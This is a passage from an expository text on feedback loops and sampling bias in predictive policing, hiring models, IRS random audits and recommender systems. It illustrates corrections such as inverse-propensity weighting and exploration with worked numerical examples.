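The proposed correction discards some discoveries by recording a crime discovered in one district with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If A gets 80% of patrols, the force keeps 20% of the discoveries in A and 80% of those in B. On a given day, the chance of a new record is $0.8 \times 0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.016$ for A and $0.2 \times 0.11 \times 0.8 = 0.0176$ for B. The ratio of these chances is 10 to 11 for any split of patrols, so the urn converges to the true shares.

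This is inverse-propensity weighting carried out by throwing data away, and it too works only if every district gets some patrols.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each recorded crime temporarily raising the predicted rate in the same area. They changed only the program's input data. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run. The corrected ones stayed around the right split but were still noisy.

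### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) had drawn attention to the problem in 2016 by running PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's 2010 drug-crime records. Arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard were about 200 times as common as in other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* reports that estimates from health surveys suggested drug use was much more widespread.

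According to the American Mathematical Society's summary, the simulated program targeted Black people about twice as often as white people, although estimated drug use was similar. This disparity came from the old arrest records and appeared even when extra patrols produced no extra arrests. When Lum and Isaac added arrests in the targeted areas, the algorithm predicted more and more crime there. The twofold figure therefore measures only the bias inherited from the records, not the effect of this feedback loop.

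The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use predictions PredPol had made for a real police force. The study also assumed that people commit drug offences near their homes. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* calls this assumption reasonable because about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and adds that the feedback would occur even if the first records were representative.

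### Crimes that the public reports

One objection is that much of the data comes from victims. People report burglaries and stolen cars whether or not a patrol is nearby, so these reports shouldn't contribute to the feedback loop in the same way as crimes police find on patrol.

Ensign and colleagues extended the urn to include such reports. Let $w$ be the weight on reported crimes and $1-w$ the weight on discovered ones. If people report crime at the true rate in both districts, B's share of patrols $x$ settles where

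$$(1-w)(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\,x(1-x) + w\lambda_B - w(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)\,x = 0.$$

If the rates are 10% and 11% and the force uses only discoveries, B gets every patrol. Giving reports a weight of just 10% cuts B's share to 62.4%, and equal weights cut it to 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland districts, equal weights give the busier one 59.9% instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reports don't remove the error completely, but judging by these numbers, the objection seems largely right for crimes that people reliably report.

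Reports from the public do much less to correct the feedback loop for drug possession, which usually has no victim to call the police. Reporting also varies by area and type of crime. If residents of one district report a smaller share of their burglaries, the police will underestimate crime there even without a feedback loop. PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback in the simulations that included many reported crimes.

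In field trials in Los Angeles, officers received patrol maps from the algorithm on randomly chosen days and from human analysts on the others. The ethnic mix of people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two sets of days, which is evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. But the analysts also worked from past crime records, so both sets of maps could have had the same bias. The trials also didn't test the effect of retraining the algorithm for years on the crimes police discovered.

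### Hiring with a bonus for uncertainty

An employer that screens applicants with a model trained on past interviews has little data on outcomes for the kinds of people it rarely interviewed. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied this problem using 88,666 applications made between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

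Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two models. A standard model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model used an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimate. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 12% with a standard error of 1 point, and another has 10% with a standard error of 5 points because the company has interviewed few similar people. If the bonus is one standard error, they score 13% and 15%, so the second gets the interview. Li and colleagues updated each model with the outcomes of the applicants it picked, but only the exploring model's choices took the value of learning into account.

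| Who chooses | Hired, as a share of those interviewed | Black or Hispanic share of those interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models also selected more women than the recruiters did. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The standard model selected about a third as many of them for interviews as that share would suggest, and the exploring model selected almost twice as many as that share would suggest.

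On these figures, most of the improvement over the recruiters came from better prediction, and exploration cost about five hires per 100 interviews. The exploring model still did better on hiring yield than a standard model with quotas for each group. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the models still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. (For the exploring model, removing them mainly meant more Asian and fewer white applicants.)

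### Outcomes for people nobody interviewed

Many of the applicants the models picked had never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated the hiring yields in three ways.

They first looked only at applicants the recruiters had interviewed. Those with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. A score that imitated the recruiters' choices had almost no relationship with hiring, and if anything a slightly negative one. But this comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters chose not to interview, so they might still have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants.

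The yields in the table come from inverse-propensity weighting, which works here only if the recruiters didn't act on useful information missing from the data. Li and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because recruiters never met the applicants and generally didn't see cover letters, although they did see details that the data simplify, such as the name of a university.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the remaining test compared strict and lenient recruiters, much as the lending studies compared loan officers. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters didn't seem to notice anything useful that wasn't in the data. Among borderline applicants, those with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be hired and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

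The models beat the recruiters under all three methods, but each method measures success by whether the company hired someone, so if its interviewers were biased, a model could score well by predicting that bias. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for a small number of employees, and these favoured the models, but they call this evidence noisy. They also found no reports of companies using exploring models to hire.

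### What random tax audits are for

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits some tax returns because they look suspicious and others at random. Random audits bring in less money per case, but audits of suspicious returns can't replace them.

Suppose 10% of returns look suspicious and understate the tax due by $5,000 on average, while the rest understate it by an average of $500. The overall average is $950, and almost half of the missing tax is on returns that look fine. If the IRS audits only suspicious returns, it finds the $5,000 average but learns nothing about the rest. If a new tax dodge then doubles the understatement on ordinary-looking returns, its audit results don't change.

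The IRS uses its random audits, called the National Research Program, to estimate the tax gap (the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time) and to train the scoring system that picks suspicious returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) notes that the IRS doesn't train this system on the results of risk-based audits. The scores therefore don't determine which returns the next version learns from, so the system avoids the usual retraining loop.

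### One set of audits for both purposes

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the average understatement. They treated the returns randomly audited from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns each year, and the results became available after a delay. For the first two years, every method chose returns at random.

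Adaptive bin sampling groups tax returns by predicted understatement and draws more often from the groups with higher predictions. Every return within a group has the same chance of being audited. Suppose there are three groups of 1,000 returns, and the IRS makes 10 of its 100 draws from the lowest group and 60 from the highest. A return then has a 1% chance of an audit in the lowest group and a 6% chance in the highest. Because the IRS knows these chances, it can use inverse-propensity weighting to get an estimate that is correct on average, however bad the predictions are.

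| How the audits were chosen | Revenue | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions (greedy) | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% at random, the rest greedy | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
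| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The spread is the standard deviation over 20 repetitions. Apart from fully random selection, the methods' revenues were too close to separate statistically.

Henderson and colleagues favour adaptive bin sampling because its estimate has no systematic error, and they regard estimates without that guarantee as unacceptable for many public uses. For a single year's estimate, though, the simpler mixture with 10% random audits was more accurate. Its typical error, which combines average error and spread, was about 10%, compared with 25% for adaptive bin sampling. The mixture's estimate comes from a model, which can reuse data from earlier years but may be wrong in the same direction year after year.

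The greedy method raised plenty of revenue without deliberate exploration, probably because the returns varied so much. Henderson and colleagues warn that the result may not hold with a larger population and budget. A method with an uncertainty bonus, like the one in hiring, audited more people with high incomes but raised no more money. Understatements at high incomes are hard to predict, so these returns kept getting a large bonus. In hiring, the bonus is useful when uncertainty comes from having interviewed few similar people, because more interviews reduce it. More audits may not reduce the uncertainty about wealthy taxpayers if their understatements are erratic or auditors often miss them.

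### The shrinking random sample

The random audit programme has become much smaller. It sampled 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 for most years from 2006 to 2015. Since then it has sampled about 4,000 a year, except for 8,000 in 2019 and 1,500 in 2020. These figures come from *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS attributes the cut to declining resources.

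Since tax year 2020, the IRS has used machine-learning models to choose the whole sample of returns it uses to estimate the tax gap. For 2021 it drew 1,500 returns from groups designed to reveal new kinds of non-compliance, with every return having some chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to lead to large changes in tax. Officials expected to keep the total at 4,000, and conceded that the smaller sample makes the tax gap estimate less certain. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers and now includes fewer than 500. To compensate, the IRS is exploring ways to add data from risk-based audits, which would bring back the selection problem unless it corrects for how it chose those audits. According to GAO, by August 2025 the IRS had documented most of how its models work but had paused work on a process for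 validating them.

The IRS has also stopped publishing tax gap estimates for now. The last one, from October 2024, put the gap at $696 billion for 2022. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, relays a New York Times report that the Trump administration held up the next one, due in autumn 2025. It was still missing in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026), whose headline figure subtracts late payments and money the IRS expects to recover. The IRS also started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, as the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes reports from an inspector general's review. New random audits would be the best way to find out whether people respond by paying less of what they owe. Projections can't show this, because the IRS made those for 2020 and 2021 by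 assuming that compliance rates were the same as in 2014–2016.

Selecting returns at random doesn't reveal what auditors miss on the returns they examine. The IRS adjusts for this statistically, which raises its estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. GAO criticised the IRS for not having studied the causes.

### Who bears the cost of random selection

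An applicant who is interviewed for exploration usually benefits, while the company spends staff time and another applicant loses a place. In tax and policing, the people selected bear much of the burden. More than half of the random audits in the simulation found almost nothing, so honest taxpayers had their whole return closely checked for the sake of the statistics. Random selection does spread the burden, though, whereas risk-based selection can keep returning to the same groups.

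The law treats the three cases differently. Federal rules require statistically valid estimates of some improper payments, which gives the IRS a legal reason for random audits, although guidance since 2021 leaves agencies more discretion over how precise the estimates must be. In hiring, places explicitly reserved for particular groups often face legal challenges, but an uncertainty bonus doesn't require them and can work without data on race or gender. In the United States, police generally need some grounds for suspicion before they stop a person, so a force can randomise where it patrols more easily than whom it stops.

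### How much is enough

Choosing a small share of cases at random may be enough to improve a model's estimates. In the tax simulation, making 10% of audits random cut the average error from 16.4% to 6.1%. It also lowered revenue by about 5%, though that drop could have been due to chance. But 60 random audits a year were far too few to measure the average understatement on their own.

With 600 random audits, that estimate had a spread of 14.7%. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about 9% with 1,500 audits, 6% with 4,000 and 3% with 14,000. The real programme uses a more careful design, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much precision the IRS lost by shrinking it. In the simulation, each audit chosen at random instead of by the greedy method brought in about $7,000 less. For 4,000 audits a year, that comes to roughly $30 million, which is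 small compared with the tax gap. The true cost is probably higher, because the IRS can pick its risk-based audits from the whole country and random audits take longer.

The number of patrols needed also depends on the size of the difference. If one district has a crime rate of 11% and the other 10%, a police force would need about 15,000 patrols in each, or 40 years of daily visits, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Random patrols can reveal large differences much sooner, and for differences this small the force could split its patrols evenly.

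## Exposure bias and homogenisation in recommender systems

A recommender system picks the videos, songs or products that a site shows each visitor. It learns mostly from clicks on the items it chose to show, which causes exposure bias. An item may have few clicks because people dislike it or because few people saw it. Click records also have position bias, because people click more on items near the top of a page, whatever those items are.

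These biases can affect much of what people consume. About 80% of Netflix viewing comes from recommendations, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026).

### Two equally good videos

Suppose a site has two videos, A and B, and 10% of the people who notice either one click on it. The site happens to list A above B. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) approximate the effect of rank $n$ on clicks by $n^{-0.8}$ in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. An item in second place then gets 57% of the clicks it would get in first. Of every 1,000 visitors, 100 click on A and 57 on B, so A looks more popular and the site keeps it on top.

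More visitors only give the site stronger evidence that 5.7% of visitors click on B and 10% on A, which doesn't correct the mistake. B could even be the better video and still stay in second place, because to overtake A from there it would have to attract more than 17.4% of the people who notice it.

How much A's share grows depends on how the site uses past clicks to decide what to show. If the site always lists both videos, A's share of new clicks stays at 63.5%, which is a stall. If it shows only the video with more clicks, A gets every click from then on. If it picks one video at random in proportion to past clicks, the shares settle at a random level, as in the urn model of police patrols.

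On a site with thousands of items, the popular ones also have the most data. Aridor and colleagues describe how this leads to popularity bias. When the system has too few plays of a less popular item to predict who would like it, it tends to recommend a popular one instead, which then collects even more data.

### A simulated community

Homogenisation means that people's consumption becomes more alike. A common measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two people have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two people have each watched ten films and four films are on both lists, the index is 4/16, or 25%.

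Chaney and colleagues used this index in a simulation with 100 users and 100 rounds, with ten new items appearing in each round. Users had fixed tastes, and each item had a value between 0 and 1 for each user, depending on how well it matched those tastes. Users could estimate this value well but not perfectly in advance. In every round, each user chose the item they had not yet chosen with the highest estimated value multiplied by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's rank. Rank therefore mattered a lot. For example, an item with an estimated value of 0.9 in fifth place scores 0.25 and loses to an item with an estimated value of 0.3 in first place.

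They compared four kinds of recommender:

- popularity, which ranks items by how many users have chosen them;
- content filtering, which matches an item's attributes to those of items the user chose before;
- social filtering, which favours items chosen by the user's contacts;
- matrix factorisation, which summarises each user and each item as a short list of numbers, fitted to the record of who chose what.

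Two further systems served as benchmarks. One recommended items at random, and an "ideal" one ranked them by their true value to each user.

In one version, Chaney and colleagues showed users random new items for 50 rounds, then trained each system once and ran it for another 50. In the other, they trained each system after ten rounds and retrained it every round after that. They paired each user with the person the recommender rated most similar, calculated the pair's Jaccard index, and subtracted the index the same pair would have had under the ideal system.

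When the systems were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference soon disappeared. When they were trained repeatedly, all but the random one made users more alike than the ideal system did. The gap kept growing, with no matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation gave the most popular items a larger share of consumption.

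The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Users in the retrained version spent 90 rounds with trained recommendations instead of 50, and a system trained once could recommend only items that already existed when it was trained.

Chaney and colleagues also found that users who got less value than they would have under the ideal system tended to be more homogenised. They take this as a sign that homogenisation can push some users into poor choices. But a system that has misjudged someone's tastes will probably show them generic items, which lowers the value they get and makes them more like other users. The correlation would then appear even if homogenisation itself did no harm.

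### Who counts as similar

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran it 400 times for each system, and got broadly the same results. But the same research group also found the simulation's most serious problem. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) report that they had at first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's estimate of those tastes, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. When users were paired by true tastes, matrix factorisation and content filtering made them less alike than the ideal system did, and the ideal system made them far more alike than random recommendations did.

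A small example shows how the sign can flip. Ann and Ben love jazz, while Cat loves rock. Each listens to ten albums. A recommender wrongly treats Ann and Cat as similar.

| Pair | Shared albums, ideal system | Shared albums, actual system | Change in Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Cat (similar according to the system) | 0 | 5 | 0% → 33% |
| Ann and Ben (similar in fact) | 8 | 2 | 67% → 11% |

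Pairing Ann with Cat suggests that the system has homogenised its users, and pairing her with Ben suggests the opposite, although everyone's listening is the same in both cases.

Pairing users by their true tastes has the clear advantage that the pairs stay the same throughout the simulation and across systems. When the recommender's own estimates determine the pairs, the pairs change at each retraining, and different systems are scored on different pairs. A popularity system treats all users as identical, so its choice of partner is arbitrary. Matrix factorisation learns its user profiles from past choices, so it tends to pair people who have already chosen the same items. Those pairs were not selected for their choices under the ideal system, which probably exaggerates the difference between the two systems.

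The objection also applies to treating similarity as a harm in itself. A system that serves people perfectly will recommend many of the same items to people with the same tastes, so a rise in similarity may mean that the recommendations have improved.

One of the original results is unaffected by the dispute about pairing. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, every system except the random one made them more alike than the ideal system did. The popularity system had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. In this simulation, these recommenders made the whole population more alike than its tastes warranted.

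Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulations of "filter bubbles" and found a different definition of homogenisation in each. Some measured whether one person's choices narrow over time, and others measured whether different people's choices converge. In one simulation that measured both, recommendations kept each person's choices from narrowing but made different people's choices more alike. Two studies that seem to disagree may therefore both be right.

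### When tastes themselves change

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, tastes never change, so any extra similarity comes from what the systems show people. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when recommendations also change a person's tastes, which is a performative effect. They call a system's narrow selection of items a filter bubble and the change in the user's own interests an echo chamber.

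Let $\mu_t(a)$ be a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$. In their simulation, a user who sees the item clicks on it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$. For some items, a click raises the user's interest and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. Suppose that amount is 0.01. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so each display raises interest by 0.0046 on average. At an interest of −1, each display lowers it by 0.0046 on average. Mild likes and dislikes therefore tend to grow stronger.

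Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests strongly degenerate if they move away from their starting point without limit:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\| = \infty .$$

They prove that this happens for an item that the system keeps showing if each change in interest is bounded, and if interest rises on average by at least some fixed amount when it is very high and falls by at least that amount when it is very low. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest eventually moves further than any given distance from its starting point, even if it later moves back. An interest that usually drifts back to the middle can still meet this condition, because a long enough run of clicks will eventually carry it past any level.

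The recommender affects how fast this happens, and greater accuracy can make it faster. In the simulation, one system had access to the user's true interests and always showed the five strongest. It reinforced those interests faster than two standard learning algorithms that explored, and random recommendations reinforced interests the most slowly. Every system except the random one soon narrowed both its selection and the user's top interests to the same five items.

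Exploration can even speed up the process by revealing which items most reinforce a user's interests. It supplies the data that the greengrocer and the lender are missing, but a user's interests can become extreme even when the recommender has perfect data.

Jiang and colleagues propose a steady supply of new items instead. If the pool is finite, the system has to show at least one item infinitely often. If the pool keeps growing at a constant rate, the system can limit how often it shows each item. A site that shows five items a day and never shows the same one more than 100 times needs a new item every 20 days. However, they assume that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in others. If a user likes a topic, a new video on it may reinforce that taste as much as an old one. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody usually knows how real users' interests change, so their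 theorems show what could happen under certain assumptions, not how common it is.

### More varied baskets, more concentrated sales

A recommender can make each person's purchases more varied while making total sales more concentrated. Suppose ten shoppers each buy ten units of a different product, and a recommender leads them all to replace half of those units with coffee. Every basket now contains two products instead of one, but coffee has half of all sales. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squared market shares, rises from 0.10 to 0.275.

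Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in a simulation based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. They simulated two years of shopping and retrained each recommender every month. An adoption rate set how often shoppers picked from a list of 20 recommendations instead of choosing for themselves.

The study measured diversity by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and close to 1 when almost all of them go to one item. When the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100%, individual shoppers' average Gini coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender. For most recommenders, the coefficient for all purchases combined rose, so sales became more concentrated. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and the average similarity between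 shoppers more than doubled. The exception was NeuMF, the most accurate system at the start. At full adoption, it left overall concentration about where it had been without recommendations and made shoppers 33% less alike.

The measure of individual diversity is strange because it covers only the items a person has bought. Someone who buys ten units each of coffee and vitamins has a Gini coefficient of 0, the best possible score. Someone who buys ten units of coffee and one each of eight other things scores 0.44 and so counts as less diverse. The simulation also treated product categories as items, so it can't show whether people bought a wider range of products within a category.

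In a follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) called the rise in individual diversity "illusory". Using Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm, they found that individual diversity fell month after month at every adoption rate from 0 to 100%. But at 0% nobody followed any recommendations, so the recommender can't have caused the decline there. Part of the decline probably comes from the measure, since someone who has bought each item only once scores 0, meaning perfectly even consumption, and their consumption can become uneven only as they make repeat purchases. Comparing adoption rates at the same date is a better guide to the recommender's effect. In that comparison, higher adoption still went with more even individual consumption, strongly on Last.fm and only mildly on Amazon.

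The effects on the whole population depended on the dataset. On Amazon, one system raised the overall Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, overall concentration changed little, and no system made listeners more than about 15% more alike.

### Diversity on live platforms

Field experiments have also had opposite results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite one by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, in which recommendations based on other customers' behaviour made individual purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, tested personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify. Each person's listening became less diverse, while listening across all users spread over more podcasts.

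Whether personalisation concentrates consumption depends partly on what it is compared with. The Spotify experiment compared it with recommendations that weren't personalised. Personalisation spreads consumption out relative to showing everyone the same hits, but the same system could still concentrate it relative to letting people browse on their own.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. They fitted a choice model to the viewing data of two million American users.

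| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorisation is roughly what Netflix used ten years earlier, although Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version. By these estimates, the current system leaves viewing almost as spread out as random recommendations would, while the older methods concentrate it heavily. The simulations by Chaney and colleagues may therefore be right about the algorithms they tested but a poor guide to newer ones. The estimates come from a model, but its predictions of how viewers switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment. The estimates don't include the effect of retraining each replacement recommender on the viewing it produced.

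Aridor and colleagues report the largest direct test. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept an old version of its recommender for some of the 8.56 million subscribers in the experiment and gave the others every improvement as it came out. The improvements lowered the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and of plays by 1.2%. Plays moved from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, so the added variety didn't seem to displace titles users wanted.

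This fits the popularity-bias explanation. An improved system needs fewer plays to predict who would like a title, so it defaults to hits less often, but the least popular titles still have too few plays. Everyone who wrote the two Netflix studies worked for the company or was paid by it at the time. Netflix benefits from a finding that its recommender improves variety, but the experiment's size and random assignment make the result hard to dismiss.

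### Exposure effects on live platforms

Zielnicki and colleagues also estimated that recommending a title to an average Netflix user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. A system that treats these views as evidence of taste, without accounting for the effect of the recommendation, will overestimate how much people like the titles it already recommends.

In 2022, a Chinese short-video platform accidentally tested what happens when a recommender system shows people something it normally wouldn't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies the platform's week-long campaign of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group of users, until each user had received one. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed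 higher for weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so their ordinary behaviour was "self-censoring" and provided little evidence to correct the estimate. The system learned from their response to one extra video and then recommended more celebrity content. If this is right, self-censored data had kept the platform from correcting its underestimate, and a small amount of accidental exploration allowed it to do so.

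The explanation is plausible, but the effect is surprisingly large. About 18% of users in the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the whole increase came from the additional 16% of users, each of them added about 13% of an average user's total viewing time after one clip of under 30 seconds. The video may also have changed some users' tastes, and the experiment can't fully separate that change from what the system learned about them.

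### Audits and political content

Evidence about political content is also inconsistent. A 2020 audit of YouTube by Ribeiro and colleagues found that chains of recommendations could lead to more extreme content. Such an audit shows what viewers could reach by following recommendations, which may differ from what most viewers watch. Barlacchi and colleagues also cite experimental work that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. In a 2015 study of Facebook cited by Jiang and colleagues, users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

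### The missing test of retraining

Recommender systems that rely heavily on popularity concentrate consumption, both in the simulations and in the estimates for Netflix, but the Netflix results contradict the claim that recommenders in general do so. So far, only simulations support the claim that each round of retraining makes people more alike. The Netflix experiment compared newer algorithms with older ones, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the company had kept one algorithm and retrained it for years.

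A direct test would divide users into groups and give each group its own copy of the same recommender. The platform would retrain some copies often and others rarely, each only on its own group's clicks, and follow the groups for a year or more. In an ordinary experiment, a platform may train both versions of a recommender on everyone's clicks. Any narrowing that one version causes could then spread to the other, so it would not show up in the comparison.

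## Reweighting and exploration in recommender systems

The operator of a recommender can correct for exposure bias by giving more weight to feedback on items that people rarely see. The operator can also explore, which produces better data but may reduce viewing or sales.

### Weighting ratings

People mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like, so a site's records contain too few bad ratings. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this with inverse-propensity weighting. Let $P_{u,i}$ be the probability that the site gets a rating of item $i$ from user $u$, and let $\delta_{u,i}$ be a model's error on that rating. With $U$ users and $I$ items, they estimate the model's average error as

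$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{U \cdot I} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}} .$$

Suppose a complete record of film ratings would contain 100 five-star and 100 one-star ratings, but people submit half of the five-star ratings and only 5% of the one-star ratings. The site has 50 fives and 5 ones. Model X predicts five stars for everything, so its average error is 0.36 stars on the recorded ratings but 2 stars on the complete record. Model Y is off by one star every time, so its average error is 1 star on both. Based on the recorded ratings, the site would choose X, which can't tell good films from bad ones. Weighting corrects this by dividing each recorded error by the probability that the rating was submitted. X's estimated error is then $(50 \times 0/0.5 + 5 \times 4/0.05)/200 = 2$ stars, the same as its error on the complete record.

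Schnabel and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a test that used real film ratings and a model to fill in the missing ones. One set of predictions gave five stars to some films that deserved one, and another did so for the same number of films that deserved four. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, respectively. When about 5% of the ratings were visible, the unweighted estimates of these errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions appeared better. The weighted estimates were correct on average.

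As with the vouchers, rare cases make the weighted estimate noisy. If people submitted only 1% of their one-star ratings, the site would have about one, with a weight of 100, and X would seem perfect whenever none were submitted.

Several adjustments can reduce the noise. Clipping sets a minimum propensity. A minimum of 5%, for example, would cut that weight of 100 to 20. A self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $U \cdot I$. Both add some bias. The doubly robust method from lending can also reduce the noise if its predictions are reasonably good, and it adds no bias if the propensities are correct.

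### Estimating the probability of a rating

A site that randomises its own recommendations can record the propensities. When users choose what to rate, the site has to estimate those propensities. Schnabel and colleagues tried two methods of doing this.

One method compares the ratings people submit with a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items. Suppose users have submitted 5% of all possible ratings. If 40% of the submitted ratings are fives, compared with 10% in the random sample, the propensity of a five is $0.4 \times 0.05/0.1$, or 20%. If 10% of the submitted ratings are ones, compared with 40% in the sample, the propensity of a one is 1.25%. The other method, which needs no random sample, uses logistic regression to predict who rates what from recorded details such as a user's age and whether the site promoted the item.

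Schnabel and colleagues tested the first method on Yahoo's music ratings. They trained on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users had picked themselves, and tested on 5,400 users' ratings of ten random songs each. Weighting cut the mean squared error of matrix factorisation from 1.891 to 0.989. They tested the second method on 290 online workers who shopped for a coat, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093 in this test.

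Part of the difference probably comes from the random sample. In the Yahoo test, the weighted model used 5% of the random ratings to estimate its propensities, which gave it information that the unweighted model lacked about how much people like songs they didn't choose.

Both methods can miss causes that the data doesn't record. If a friend recommends a film, a user may be more likely to watch it and also more likely to enjoy it. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that weighted and doubly robust estimates are still biased in such cases. Using some random ratings to tune the propensity model removes only part of the bias, so the paper proposes also using them directly in training.

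### Weighting clicks by position

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, apply the same idea to search results. They assume that a user clicks on a result if they notice it and find it relevant, and that the chance $p_r$ of noticing it depends only on its position $r$. They then weight each click by $1/p_r$. Of the two equally good videos, A got 100 clicks in first place and B got 57 in second place, where an item gets 57% of the clicks it would get in first. Dividing B's clicks by 0.57 gives 100, the same as A's, which shows that the videos are equally popular.

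The search engine doesn't have to randomise the rankings it learns from, because users' attention already varies. But the method still needs overlap, because a result ranked so low that nobody sees it gets no clicks to weight.

The engine estimates $p_r$ with a small experiment in which it sometimes swaps the top result with a lower one. If a result gets 30 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 9 in fifth, people notice fifth place 30% as often as first. Only these ratios matter, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking does best.

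In simulations, the weighted method kept improving with more clicks and approached the performance of a system trained on complete relevance judgments. An unweighted version hardly improved with more data. It did better than the weighted method when there were few clicks, although clipping improved the weighted method in that case. Joachims and colleagues also found that overestimating small propensities is safer than underestimating them, which gives a few clicks very large weights.

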